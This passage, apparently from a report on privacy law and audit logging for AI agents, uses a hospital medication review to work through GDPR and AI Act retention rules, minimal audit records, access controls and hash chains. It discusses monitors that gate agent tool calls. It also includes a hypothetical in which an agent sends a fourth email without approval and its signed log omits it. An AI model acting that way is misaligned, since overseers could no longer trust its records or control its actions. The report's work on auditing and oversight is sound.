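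An agent can easily lose track of these limits. The chart system may label a note as coming from an addiction clinic, but the transcript may keep only the note's text, and the agent may repeat that text in its reasoning or in the memo. Part 2 doesn't generally require a hospital to store records received under the broad consent separately, but the hospital does need some way to find them before it answers a subpoena. The easiest way is to have the tool that opens a chart copy the label into the log along with the text.

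## Data minimisation law and compulsory logs

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule limits who may use a patient's data but sets no date for deleting it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long any personal data may be kept, including data about the nurse and the supplier's staff. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep AI logs for at least six months, so the two EU laws can appear to conflict when those logs contain personal data.

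The GDPR does not normally apply to an American hospital, even one that treats a French tourist, so from here on we assume the hospital is in Lyon.

### The GDPR duties that apply to a transcript

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, an organisation must state specific purposes when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The hospital could say that it keeps agent logs to detect misuse and investigate dosing errors, but not that it keeps them in case somebody asks, because that would justify keeping anything. This rules out the broadest version of the argument from hindsight, that any record might prove useful later, although the hospital can still cite a particular harm that tends to surface late. It would need a fresh justification to use the same logs to rank nurses by speed.

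Data minimisation, the duty to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, applies to what the agent reads as well as to what the log keeps. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person, which would expose less personal data. The same reasoning favours giving the hospital's agent a tool that returns only the relevant parts of a chart.

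France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the most useful guidance on the log itself. Its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) recommends recording who carried out an operation, the time, the type of operation, and a reference to the data involved. It advises against copying the data into the log. The recommendation is not binding and the CNIL wrote it with human users in mind, but it suits agents well. An entry would contain the agent's account, the officer's name, the time, the word "read" and a chart number.

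The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies. One exception covers the management of health services, which fits the medication review, and another covers legal claims. An exception would be harder to find for a software vendor's engineers who read diagnoses while fixing a fault.

A log that leaves out the chart text may still fall under this rule. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines were health data. A list of 40 chart numbers in a review of one drug is very probably health data too.

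Most of the people in the transcript never dealt with the agent. They include the 37 patients whose doses were correct, and the transcript may also name their relatives and former doctors. The AEPD warns that when several activities share one language model, the model's logs can accumulate personal data from all of them, including data about people unconnected to any of them.

These people have the same rights as the officer who typed the request. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a bank customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. A patient in Lyon could likewise ask when and why the hospital's agent had consulted their data, whereas an American patient generally has no right under HIPAA to see access logs. The nurse could ask to see the agent's guess about who had been careless. If the guess was wrong,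 the hospital should at least record that next to it.

People can ask an organisation to erase their data once it no longer needs the data for the purpose it was processing them for, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. It may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim.

Suppose one of the 37 patients makes such a request two months after the review. If the injured patient is suing and argues that the agent overlooked a fourth wrong dose, the hospital may need to keep evidence of what the agent read in the other charts. The exception covers only what the claim requires, which might be the dose and the chart number but not a psychiatric history. If no claim is expected, the hospital should delete the copied text. It would still have the chart, which French hospitals must generally keep for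 20 years.

Privacy by design requires organisations to build these limits into their systems and make the protective setting the default. The hospital could not justify storing a year of prompts by saying that its monitoring product collects them by default. For shared components such as the language model, the AEPD recommends a "no log" policy, under which the component records the source and type of each request and any content goes into a separate log for each activity. The AEPD also expects systems to support access and erasure requests from the start, which is difficult if nobody can find one patient's data among thousands of transcripts.

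### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. AI in those products is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

The medication review probably falls outside both annexes, because it checks past records and does not guide any patient's treatment. An agent that recommended doses on the ward would probably be a medical device and high-risk. Under the Act, the "provider" of that system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

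The text of the logging rule, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This means that the system must be able to log for as long as it is in use, not that anyone must keep the entries that long. The events are those relevant to

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially,
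- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale,
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The rule does not mention prompts, reasoning or the data that tools return. The aai-institute's *Record keeping* also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

Article 12 does list specific data for one group of systems, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act therefore doesn't require a record of every face scanned, even for face recognition. This is good evidence that its drafters specified content when they wanted it logged, and that they wanted little of it logged.

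Companies can easily apply the rule too broadly. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, presents a version of the biometric list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. A hospital that followed these notes might store patients' data because of a rule written for biometric systems.

But the word "relevant" can also require logging some content. If the dosing agent used the wrong weight, a log showing only that it had consulted a chart would be little help in identifying the risk. The weight would be relevant, though the rest of the chart would not.

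Articles 19 and 26 require both providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the three logging articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, so the later date would apply to the dosing agent.

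Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company has already put a system on the market by the relevant date, the logging rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union confirmed that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A hospital could therefore buy an unchanged dosing agent in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. For systems intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

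The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It could then limit Articles 12 and 19 for some medical devices, but it cannot do the same for the deployer's duty in Article 26.

### Whether the two laws conflict

Article 12 of the AI Act does not require full transcripts, though the claim that it conflicts with the GDPR partly assumes that it does. The two laws also contain rules for cases where they overlap. Under the amended Article 2(7) of the AI Act, data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on other subjects. Articles 19 and 26 make the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other EU and national law, particularly data protection law. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, and it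 suspends the right to erasure for as long as the obligation requires the data.

These provisions are slightly circular. The AI Act gives way to data protection law, which allows data to be kept to meet a duty under the AI Act. The most sensible reading is that the six-month minimum applies to the entries Article 12 requires, while the GDPR governs the rest of the log. If the general principle of storage limitation could shorten the six months, the minimum would have little effect. The exception more plausibly covers a national law that sets a definite shorter period for a certain kind of record. No court has ruled on this, because the duties do not yet apply.

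The hospital and the maker of the dosing agent still have conflicting interests in what gets logged. The maker designs the log and may include chart text to be safe. Because Article 26 covers whatever logs the system generates automatically, the hospital could then have to keep six months of text it never wanted. It could argue that the GDPR requires earlier deletion, but it would do better to settle the log's contents before buying the system. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, and these could specify how much content is enough.

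### A retention period for one log

Suppose the dosing agent first goes on the market after 2 August 2028, and on 1 September 2028 it recommends a dose for a patient in Lyon. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the log entry until at least 1 March 2029.

The GDPR sets no fixed maximum retention period, so the hospital has to work one out from its purposes. If its incident records showed that staff report nearly all dosing errors within nine months, and that an investigation takes up to three more, the entry would be useful for 12 months, until 1 September 2029. If the records justified only four months, the hospital would still keep the entry for six, because complying with the AI Act is itself a lawful purpose.

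The result agrees with CNIL guidance, which recommends keeping logs for six months to a year. The CNIL considers this long enough to detect intrusions in most cases, without accumulating data that attackers or curious staff could exploit.

The CNIL accepts longer retention periods, usually up to three years, for logs used to check whether staff misuse data. The organisation must show that misuse would put people at real risk, for instance because it handles sensitive data on a large scale, and must have documented procedures for regular checks. A hospital worried about staff looking up their neighbours could probably meet these conditions for its access entries. It would be harder to meet them for the agent's reasoning, which is of little use in detecting such lookups.

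The CNIL also says an organisation cannot justify a retention period solely by the time prosecutors have to bring charges for misuse of the data. Similar reasoning would count against keeping every entry for the ten years that French patients usually have to sue over a medical injury. The hospital can keep the entries about a known incident in case of a lawsuit and let the others expire.

A reasonable schedule for the September recommendation would be:

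| Part of the log | Delete on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full chart text, if the hospital stores it separately from the system's own log | 1 October 2028 | 30 days for staff to review alarms |
| Time, agent, responsible doctor, chart number, dose recommended, values used to calculate it, approval | 1 September 2029 | Six months under the AI Act; 12 months for investigating errors |
| Anything needed for a reported error or an expected claim | When the investigation or claim ends | The GDPR's exception for legal claims |

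This schedule makes some errors harder to investigate. If a doctor reports an error in the fifth month, investigators will have the weight and kidney result the agent used, but not a sentence elsewhere in the chart that it should have used. To find that sentence, they would have to rely on the chart system's record of earlier versions.

The hospital could reduce that cost by keeping full text for longer only when something looks wrong. Mondaq describes a later CNIL recommendation that takes this approach to filtering web traffic at work. It advises employers not to keep the content of requests unless the filter detects something malicious. An agent's mistakes are harder to detect than known malware, so a hospital using this method should also keep a small random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

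### When coded data is still personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but replacing patients' names with codes may not free the hospital from these limits. If the hospital keeps the key to the codes separately and protects it, the GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Whether the result is still personal data can depend on who holds it. The leading authority on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

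The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular in Spain. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could link the codes to names. It had created the codes for audit purposes, to prove in court, if necessary, that it had considered every comment. An AI agent's log that used codes in place of patients' names would serve much the same function.

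The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, argued that coded data is always personal data if a key exists somewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling that the comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote them in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU bodies, but the Court interprets these in line with the GDPR.

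For the hospital in Lyon, a coded log therefore remains personal data. Destroying the table of codes might not change this, because staff could match an entry made at 10:42 with the chart system's record of who opened which chart at that time.

An outside monitoring vendor could be in Deloitte's position if it received only random codes, times and tool names. Digests of seven-digit record numbers would not put it in that position, because it could easily reverse them. Digests computed with a secret key that only the hospital held would be much closer to the Board's random codes.

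Free text is harder to make anonymous for anyone. A reasoning trace that mentions a rare disease and a small village may identify the patient without a name or number. The cross-checking condition also covers the kind of leak Xu and colleagues found, in which an attacker identified customers from row counts. If the vendor passed the log to a company that could identify the patients, the data would be personal again for that transfer and for the recipient.

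Pseudonymisation also does not remove the hospital's duty to tell patients who may receive their data. According to the press release for the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Board had to tell people at the time of collection who might receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The hospital should name its monitoring vendor, or at least that type of recipient, in its privacy notice, even if the vendor never sees a patient's name.

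### When a US court orders a company to keep European data

Suppose a patient in Lyon asks a hospital to erase their data. The hospital deletes its transcript and tells its AI provider to delete the copy, but the provider is an American company under a court order to preserve every prompt, like the one OpenAI received in 2025.

The GDPR's exception for legal obligations does not help the provider, because it covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. The exception for legal claims might, since its wording is not limited to claims in European courts. However, it covers only data necessary for the claim, and a French patient's chart is unlikely to be necessary in a dispute over newspaper articles. The provider normally holds this text on the hospital's instructions, but if it keeps the text for its own lawsuit, it becomes directly responsible under the GDPR for justifying that decision.

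The provider cannot avoid an American disclosure order simply by citing the GDPR. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not deprive an American court of the power to order it. Judges weigh how important the evidence is, whether it is available elsewhere, and the interests of both countries. A company can therefore be penalised in one jurisdiction for obeying the law of the other.

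The provider's best course is to ask the judge early to exclude European data from the order. The parties in the OpenAI litigation eventually agreed to such an exclusion. Until then, the provider can move the patient's text to a restricted store and stop using it for anything else. It should tell the patient within a month why the text still exists and how to complain to the CNIL. Keeping the store in Europe would also help, because sending the data to the United States as evidence raises a separate question under the GDPR's transfer rules.

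The European Union's 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order certain companies to keep, rather than delete, all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power mainly concerns companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it, and it excludes medical devices. Unlike the American order, an order from the AI Office would count as a legal obligation under the GDPR.

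### Minimisation in US state law

The United States has no general federal duty to minimise personal data, but many states impose one on businesses. In California, businesses may collect, use and keep personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purposes, and must tell people how long they keep each category or how they decide. California's law also protects employees, so it can cover what an agent's log contains about staff. Maryland is stricter. A business there may collect only what it reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer requested, and may process sensitive data, such as health information, only if strictly necessary for that purpose. These state laws generally exempt health information that HIPAA already protects and allow businesses to keep data for legal claims, so they would have little effect on the charts in an American hospital's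 log. They matter more to other deployers, such as a Maryland retailer whose agent handles a refund. The retailer would have difficulty justifying a transcript that included what the customer said about an illness.

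## The smallest record that still supports accountability

Data minimisation laws let an organisation keep only what it needs, so it has to work out what that is. For an agent's log, it can start from the decisions an auditor has to reach and work back to the entries those decisions require. The resulting minimal record keeps the facts needed to establish what the agent did and who is responsible, and leaves out the content. From here on, the hospital in the medication review is American again.

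### What an auditor has to decide

Nian and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated policy or violated it. The person or component responsible is r, and σ is whatever protects the evidence against unnoticed changes. Each part depends on a different property of the log:

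| Part | Property of the log | In the medication review |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | Which charts the agent opened, and to whom it sent email |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | That the officer rejected one version of the email and approved the next |
| ν | Policy checkability | Whether an auditor can test those actions against the hospital's rules |
| r | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the chart system's query back to the agent and the officer |
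| σ | Evidence integrity | Whether someone could have changed an entry afterwards |

A log can do well on one property and badly on another, and its results can also be mixed within a single property. For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues measure both coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive in the entries. If the hospital logged all 40 chart openings but kept only two of the five fields needed for each, it would score 100% on coverage and 40% on fidelity. An auditor would know that the agent had opened 40 charts but would know little about each opening.

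Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts its evidence, not as a sixth property in this framework. They name selective recording as one way to respect privacy, but don't establish how much an organisation can leave out before audits start to fail.

### Why one missing field can defeat an audit

A proposition in the same paper about structural policies gives part of the answer. These policies are rules a machine can check, such as "a person must approve this action first". Checking each rule requires certain fields. If one of them is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable, meaning the auditor cannot determine whether it was followed.

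To check the rule, the auditor needs the whole set of fields. The relevant entries together do not contain the whole set, so the auditor can't complete the check, no matter how many entries there are. If the hospital's software never recorded who approved an email, for example, a million entries about searches and response times would not help.

The proposition suggests that removing fields no rule needs is a safe way to shrink a log, since those fields can't affect whether an auditor can check the rules. It doesn't prove that a log with every required field is reliable, because some entries may be false or missing.

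### The evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools they built. In one, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, which is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. The count should also be treated with some caution, because when they ran a later version of the scanner on the assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

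A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and it writes a signed log. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so people would be unlikely to notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

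The Aegis results are good evidence that careful logging need not slow an agent down. But Aegis recorded the full parameters and output of each call, so the results are not evidence that a small log is enough for accountability.

The remaining experiments tested what investigators can recover after losing the logs. The researchers had each agent's model leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, which someone with the right key could detect later. In teams of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The pattern has to be in the text from the start and can't show whether an agent followed a rule, so a hospital shouldn't count on it to replace a log.

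Nobody has yet used the framework to fully audit a deployed system. Nian and colleagues also let each organisation decide how high its log must score.

### Deriving the fields from the rules

The hospital first writes down the rules it expects someone to check and gives each a version number, so an auditor can tell which wording applied on the day. It then turns each rule into a comparison that a computer could make. For outside email, the computer might check whether an authorised person approved the same text to the same recipient before the agent sent each message. That check requires the recipient, something that identifies the text, the approver, the decision, and the times of approval and sending. The hospital keeps every field that at least one rule needs, adds any that a law requires, and drops the rest.

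Sometimes a less revealing value is enough. Checking a rule against emailing outside the company, for example, requires only the part of the recipient's address after the @ sign (Oswal, 2026, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*).

Applied to five rules for the medication review, the method gives this:

| Rule | Fields it needs | Can an auditor decide it from the minimal record? |
|---|---|---|
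| The agent works only for a named employee, during the period that person authorised | Agent's account and version, employee, start and end of the permission, time of each action | Yes |
| The agent opens only the charts of patients who received the drug, and only the sections the task needs | Chart number, sections returned | Yes, with the pharmacy's list of patients and the list of permitted sections |
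| Every chart gets a result, and a pharmacist checks each one marked wrong or unclear | Chart number, dose ordered, dose given, result, pharmacist, time of the check | Yes, though this doesn't prove that the result was right |
| An authorised person approves the exact text of each outside email before the agent sends it | Recipient, digest of the text, approver, decision, times of approval and sending | Yes |
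| No outside email identifies a patient | The text itself | No, but the hospital can read sent emails in its mail system |

The run would produce about 50 entries. At 200 characters each, they would fill three or four pages and omit any psychiatric history or guess that a nurse was careless. They would still be protected health information (PHI), and the patient's lawyer could demand them. A company should write its minimal record assuming that an opponent will read it.

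Federal guidance broadly supports this approach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces for companies selling cloud services to the government. The catalogue's basic control requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. The organisation must also explain why the events it logs are adequate for investigating incidents. A further control limits the personal information in audit records to elements listed in the organisation's privacy risk assessment, but FedRAMP's baselines don't include that control. According to NIST's commentary, copied in *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, surplus information is also worth leaving out because it can mislead investigators or make it harder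 to find what they need.

A hospital might be tempted to skip the exercise and adopt a ready-made list. One comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft standard IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) requires an agent's audit log to record at least

- the agent,
- the user or system it acts for,
- the tool or resource,
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it,
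- the time and an identifier that links related entries,
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision,
- any later withdrawal of access, with the cause.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this list leaves out parameters such as an email's recipient. A hospital that kept only these items could not check its approval rule. It might also store risk assessments that none of its rules use.

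The method has its own weakness, because people forget fields. In Oswal's system, the software withholds any field that nobody has classified. If a policy needed that field, the policy stops matching and the operator can correct the mistake. But a gap in a log may go unnoticed for a year, until an auditor needs the missing field and nobody can supply it.

The hospital should therefore test its list before relying on it. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole records, and counting how often auditors still reach the right verdict. A verdict of "undecidable" counts as right when the evidence is missing. Zhao has not yet run the test, but a hospital could try it on a few past incidents in an afternoon.

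### A second record that the agent does not write

Even when a log has all the right fields, its reliability depends on whoever wrote it. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a user to approve the recipient and attachment through a separate permission server.

For one email, the records from the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway all match, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation that someone gave in the chat window, but the permission server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. If the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, the auditor would have to call the email undecidable.

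Such a claim is harder to prove than to disprove. Suppose the agent's log contains three approved emails. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a fourth without approval and its software hadn't logged it, so an auditor who sees only the log can't conclude that the claim is true. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect existing entries and can't reveal one that the software never wrote. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account.

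The hospital's mail server and chart system already keep independent records of the most important actions. The hospital needs to make sure that these records carry the same identifier as the agent's log entries, and that the agent cannot send mail or open charts by another route. Zhao recommends keeping only the necessary fields in this second record too. Otherwise, chart text that the hospital removed from its agent log might still be in a gateway's log.

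Some entries may disappear anyway. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that partial evidence can still narrow down what a system did. If the hospital has a reliable record that the agent's account could read charts but not send mail, it can rule out that a missing entry was for an email sent from that account.

### Questions the minimal record leaves open

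An auditor can tell from the minimal record that the agent opened 40 charts and marked three doses as wrong, but not why it treated an ambiguous nursing note as harmless, or whether it suspected a fourth wrong dose and changed its mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logging reasoning traces and rejected plans, which would help with such questions, although traces can mislead.

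If the memo to the hospital's lawyer mentioned two wrong doses and the minimal record contained three, an auditor who saw both would notice at once. But if the memo gave the right number and described a dangerous overdose as minor, the auditor would have to compare the memo with the charts. The hospital can do this, but an outside auditor may not be able to, because the memo is probably privileged.

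Rules about meaning cause the same difficulty. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies, and their open research problems include a rule much like the hospital's ban on identifying patients. The hospital can partly address the problem by adding a structural rule that requires a named reviewer to check each outside email for patient details and record the result. An auditor could then confirm that the check took place, but not that the reviewer was right.

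A log also can't show what the officer understood when approving the email. The approval times may offer a hint, because someone who approved 50 emails in two minutes can't have read them.

### Two retention periods

The hospital can cover many of these gaps by keeping the full transcript for a short time and the minimal record for much longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers do something similar, storing complete activity logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation requires. Incident reports could then include redacted logs, and investigators could have access to fuller ones.

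Governments have used split retention schedules for other kinds of log. According to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023), a 2021 White House memorandum required federal agencies to keep security event logs for at least 30 months, but full copies of their network traffic for only 72 hours. The current policy, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), separates logs for live monitoring from logs for later investigation. According to the security company Akamai, monitoring logs must stay searchable for six months and investigation logs must stay retrievable for 12 months.

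The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* also offers a precedent for discarding working material from AI. It allows agencies to destroy some AI records once they no longer need them, and others once they have created the next version. If a hospital copied this approach, its software should record the rejection of the email before anyone deletes the draft, because the rejection is part of the evidence that the approval rule worked.

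A reasonable schedule for the hospital would be:

| | Full transcript | Minimal record |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | Six years |
| Storage | Encrypted, separate from the general monitoring store | Protected against changes, with a copy the agent cannot reach |
| Who can read it by default | Nobody | Safety, compliance and security staff, each limited to the fields they need |
| At the end | Software deletes every copy the hospital controls | Software deletes it |

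A six-year retention period matches how long many American hospitals already keep access logs. The hospital in Lyon would have to justify keeping most of the fields for more than a year.

Thirty days gives staff time to review alarms and receive the first complaints, which a much shorter period often would not. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that session transcripts were the richest single source of evidence. OpenClaw also writes separate log files, which it deletes after 24 hours. If a hospital deleted its transcripts that quickly, a patient-safety officer returning on Monday could not reconstruct an error from Friday night.

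### Who may open a full transcript

Access should depend on an event, such as an alarm or a complaint, as well as on a person's job. For the hospital, the rules might look like this:

| Reader | Trigger | What they may read |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | Every run, while it is under way | All of it, but staff receive only the alarm and the steps that caused it |
| Patient-safety reviewer | An alarm, a reported error, a complaint or random selection | The run concerned |
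| Security analyst | A suspected intrusion or misuse of the agent's account | The minimal record, then the suspicious steps if necessary |
| Hospital's lawyer | An expected lawsuit, a subpoena, or an alarm on a run that used legal files | The run concerned |
| Patient | A request | The entries about their own chart |

A reviewer would enter a reason, and a second person would approve the request. The reviewer could then read that one run for a few days, but not change or export it. In an emergency, the approval could come afterwards. The software would add each opening to the minimal record, so that an auditor could later see who had read what. NIST's catalogue contains similar optional controls, including read-only access for selected staff and a requirement that two people authorise moving or deleting audit information.

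Records of runs that used legal files go to the lawyer first because wider access would weaken the hospital's claim that the material is confidential. A manager who wanted to compare nurses' error rates would have no valid trigger for access.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that patients see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. One of the 37 patients with correct doses might learn that the agent read their medication list on 2 March to look for dosing errors, that the patient-safety officer authorized this, and whom to contact about it.

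NIST is stricter about when to record content. Under its control on session audits, an organisation records what happens in a user's session only in circumstances it has defined, and consults its lawyers. Open Security Architecture, which reproduces NIST's commentary, gives suspicion of a specific person as an example of such a circumstance. The hospital's schedule records every run and restricts who may look at the records. That is justified for an agent that handles drug doses, since the hospital often won't suspect an error until the run is over, but NIST's approach seems better for an agent that books meeting rooms.

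### How a litigation hold changes the schedule

Suppose the medication review takes place on 2 March 2027. The hospital would normally delete the full transcript on 1 April 2027 and the minimal record on 2 March 2033. But the three wrong doses make a lawsuit likely, so the hospital's lawyer places a hold on the run the same day. The deletion software then skips everything with that run's identifier.

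The hold stops deletion but doesn't give anyone new permission to read the transcript. A reviewer who opened it in March 2027 would need a new reason to open it in 2028. If the lawsuit settles on 15 June 2029 and the lawyer releases the hold, the hospital deletes the transcript unless another duty applies, because the 30 days have already passed, but it keeps the minimal record until 2033.

A complaint can also arrive after the transcript has expired. Suppose a different review ran on 5 March, its transcript expired on 4 April, and the patient complains on 20 April. If the hospital had no earlier reason to expect a claim, the deletion was routine and not spoliation. From 20 April the hospital must preserve the minimal record, the charts and the mail server's entries. Prosecutors applying the "reliable account" test that Robinson describes would have the same material, and nobody knows yet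 whether they would accept it.

### Harm that appears after the transcript has gone

That late complaint is the main argument against keeping the full transcript for only a short period. Cybersecurity experts raised the same concern about the 72-hour rule for network traffic, according to Nextgov, because agencies were unlikely to detect a breach so quickly. Medical harm can also appear slowly, as when a wrong dose gradually damages a patient's kidneys.

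As in Lyon, the hospital can keep some transcripts for longer, perhaps a year. These would be the suspicious runs, including those in which a person rejected an action, and a random sample of the others. If a fault affects one run in 20, a random sample of 60 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, since the chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The sample would let investigators study a recurring fault long after most transcripts had been deleted, but it would rarely help a patient find out what happened in a particular run.

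For that patient, the minimal record still contains the doses the agent compared, and the chart system may hold the version of the chart the agent read. But even with better design, nobody could show how the agent interpreted an unexpected clue, such as the pharmacist's remark about the label.

Avoiding it also creates a considerable privacy risk. A hospital that ran 20 such reviews a day would hold 600 transcripts at any time under a 30-day limit, with up to 24,000 copied charts. Under a one-year limit, it would hold 7,300 transcripts and up to 292,000 copied charts. Keeping that many may be justified for an agent that recommends doses on the ward, where one undetected fault could injure many people, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that only reviews past records.

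### Whether brief capture already exposes too much

Privacy advocates can object to keeping any copy, even for 30 days, because a single successful theft would expose it. A court order can also require a 30-day copy to be kept for years, as OpenAI's customers found in 2025. Disguising names offers limited protection, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

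Sensitive text can spread easily within a transcript, as it did in the coding sessions that Khan and Kumar K S examined. Of the 1,326 records with credential-like strings, only 44 were prompts that people had written. Another 654 were the agents' own messages and 628 were tool-call parameters, so the agents had been repeating secrets and passing them into commands.

The text exists somewhere whether or not the hospital saves a transcript. The agent needs the text to work, and the AI provider may keep a copy too. The hospital's own copy adds to a risk that already exists.

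Filtering the text before saving it also helps. Khan and Kumar K S built a log that removed sensitive strings first. It contained none of the credential-like strings and took up 15.2 megabytes, compared with 76.1 for the raw transcripts. But a filter can remove only what it detects, and patients' histories are harder to detect than passwords.

For the most sensitive work, the objection is strong enough that the hospital should not save the full transcript. An agent that reads therapists' notes or the lawyer's files could write only the minimal record. A monitor could still read the text during the run and store only the alarms it raises. Without the transcript, the hospital would have little chance of reconstructing a subtle mistake, so it should also limit what such an agent can do, beginning with its ability to send email outside the hospital.

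## Recording an action without storing its content

The hospital would keep only the minimal record of its most sensitive work, but an auditor still has to confirm that the agent sent the email the officer approved. A digest makes this possible by letting a log identify a document exactly without containing it. In 2026, several researchers built agent logs around digests. But digests used carelessly protect private content much less than they seem to.

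### Digests and hash chains

SHA-256, the digest function most of these logs use, produces a 64-character digest whether the input is one word or 40 charts. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, or to recover an input from its digest except by guessing inputs and testing them.

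When the officer approves the supplier email, the hospital's software can record the digest of its text with the approval. The mail server then records the digest of the text it sends. If the two match, the officer approved that exact text, and neither log needs to contain it. In the compliant email that Zhao describes, the permission server, the agent and the mail gateway all recorded the same digest for an attachment within about four seconds, so an auditor could match the three logs without opening the file.

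The systems must first write the data in exactly the same way, since an extra space or a different order of fields would change the digest. Most designs therefore use a canonical form, a fixed format in which the same data always produces the same characters.

To protect the order of a whole log, engineers link its entries into a hash chain. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses the standard formula:

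hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the digest stored with the previous entry, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is SHA-256. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of hᵢ₋₁.

Suppose entry 7 records the officer's rejection of the first email, entry 8 the approval of the second, and entry 9 its sending. If someone later changes the approver's name in entry 8, the entry no longer matches its digest, h₈. Replacing h₈ with a new digest would not hide the change, because the software calculated h₉ from the old h₈. The forger would also have to recompute every later digest.

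A person who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute the chain of digests. The usual defence is an anchor, a copy of the latest digest that the hospital regularly gives to someone outside its control. If the hospital then rewrote the entries behind that digest, the new chain would no longer contain the digest that the outsider holds.

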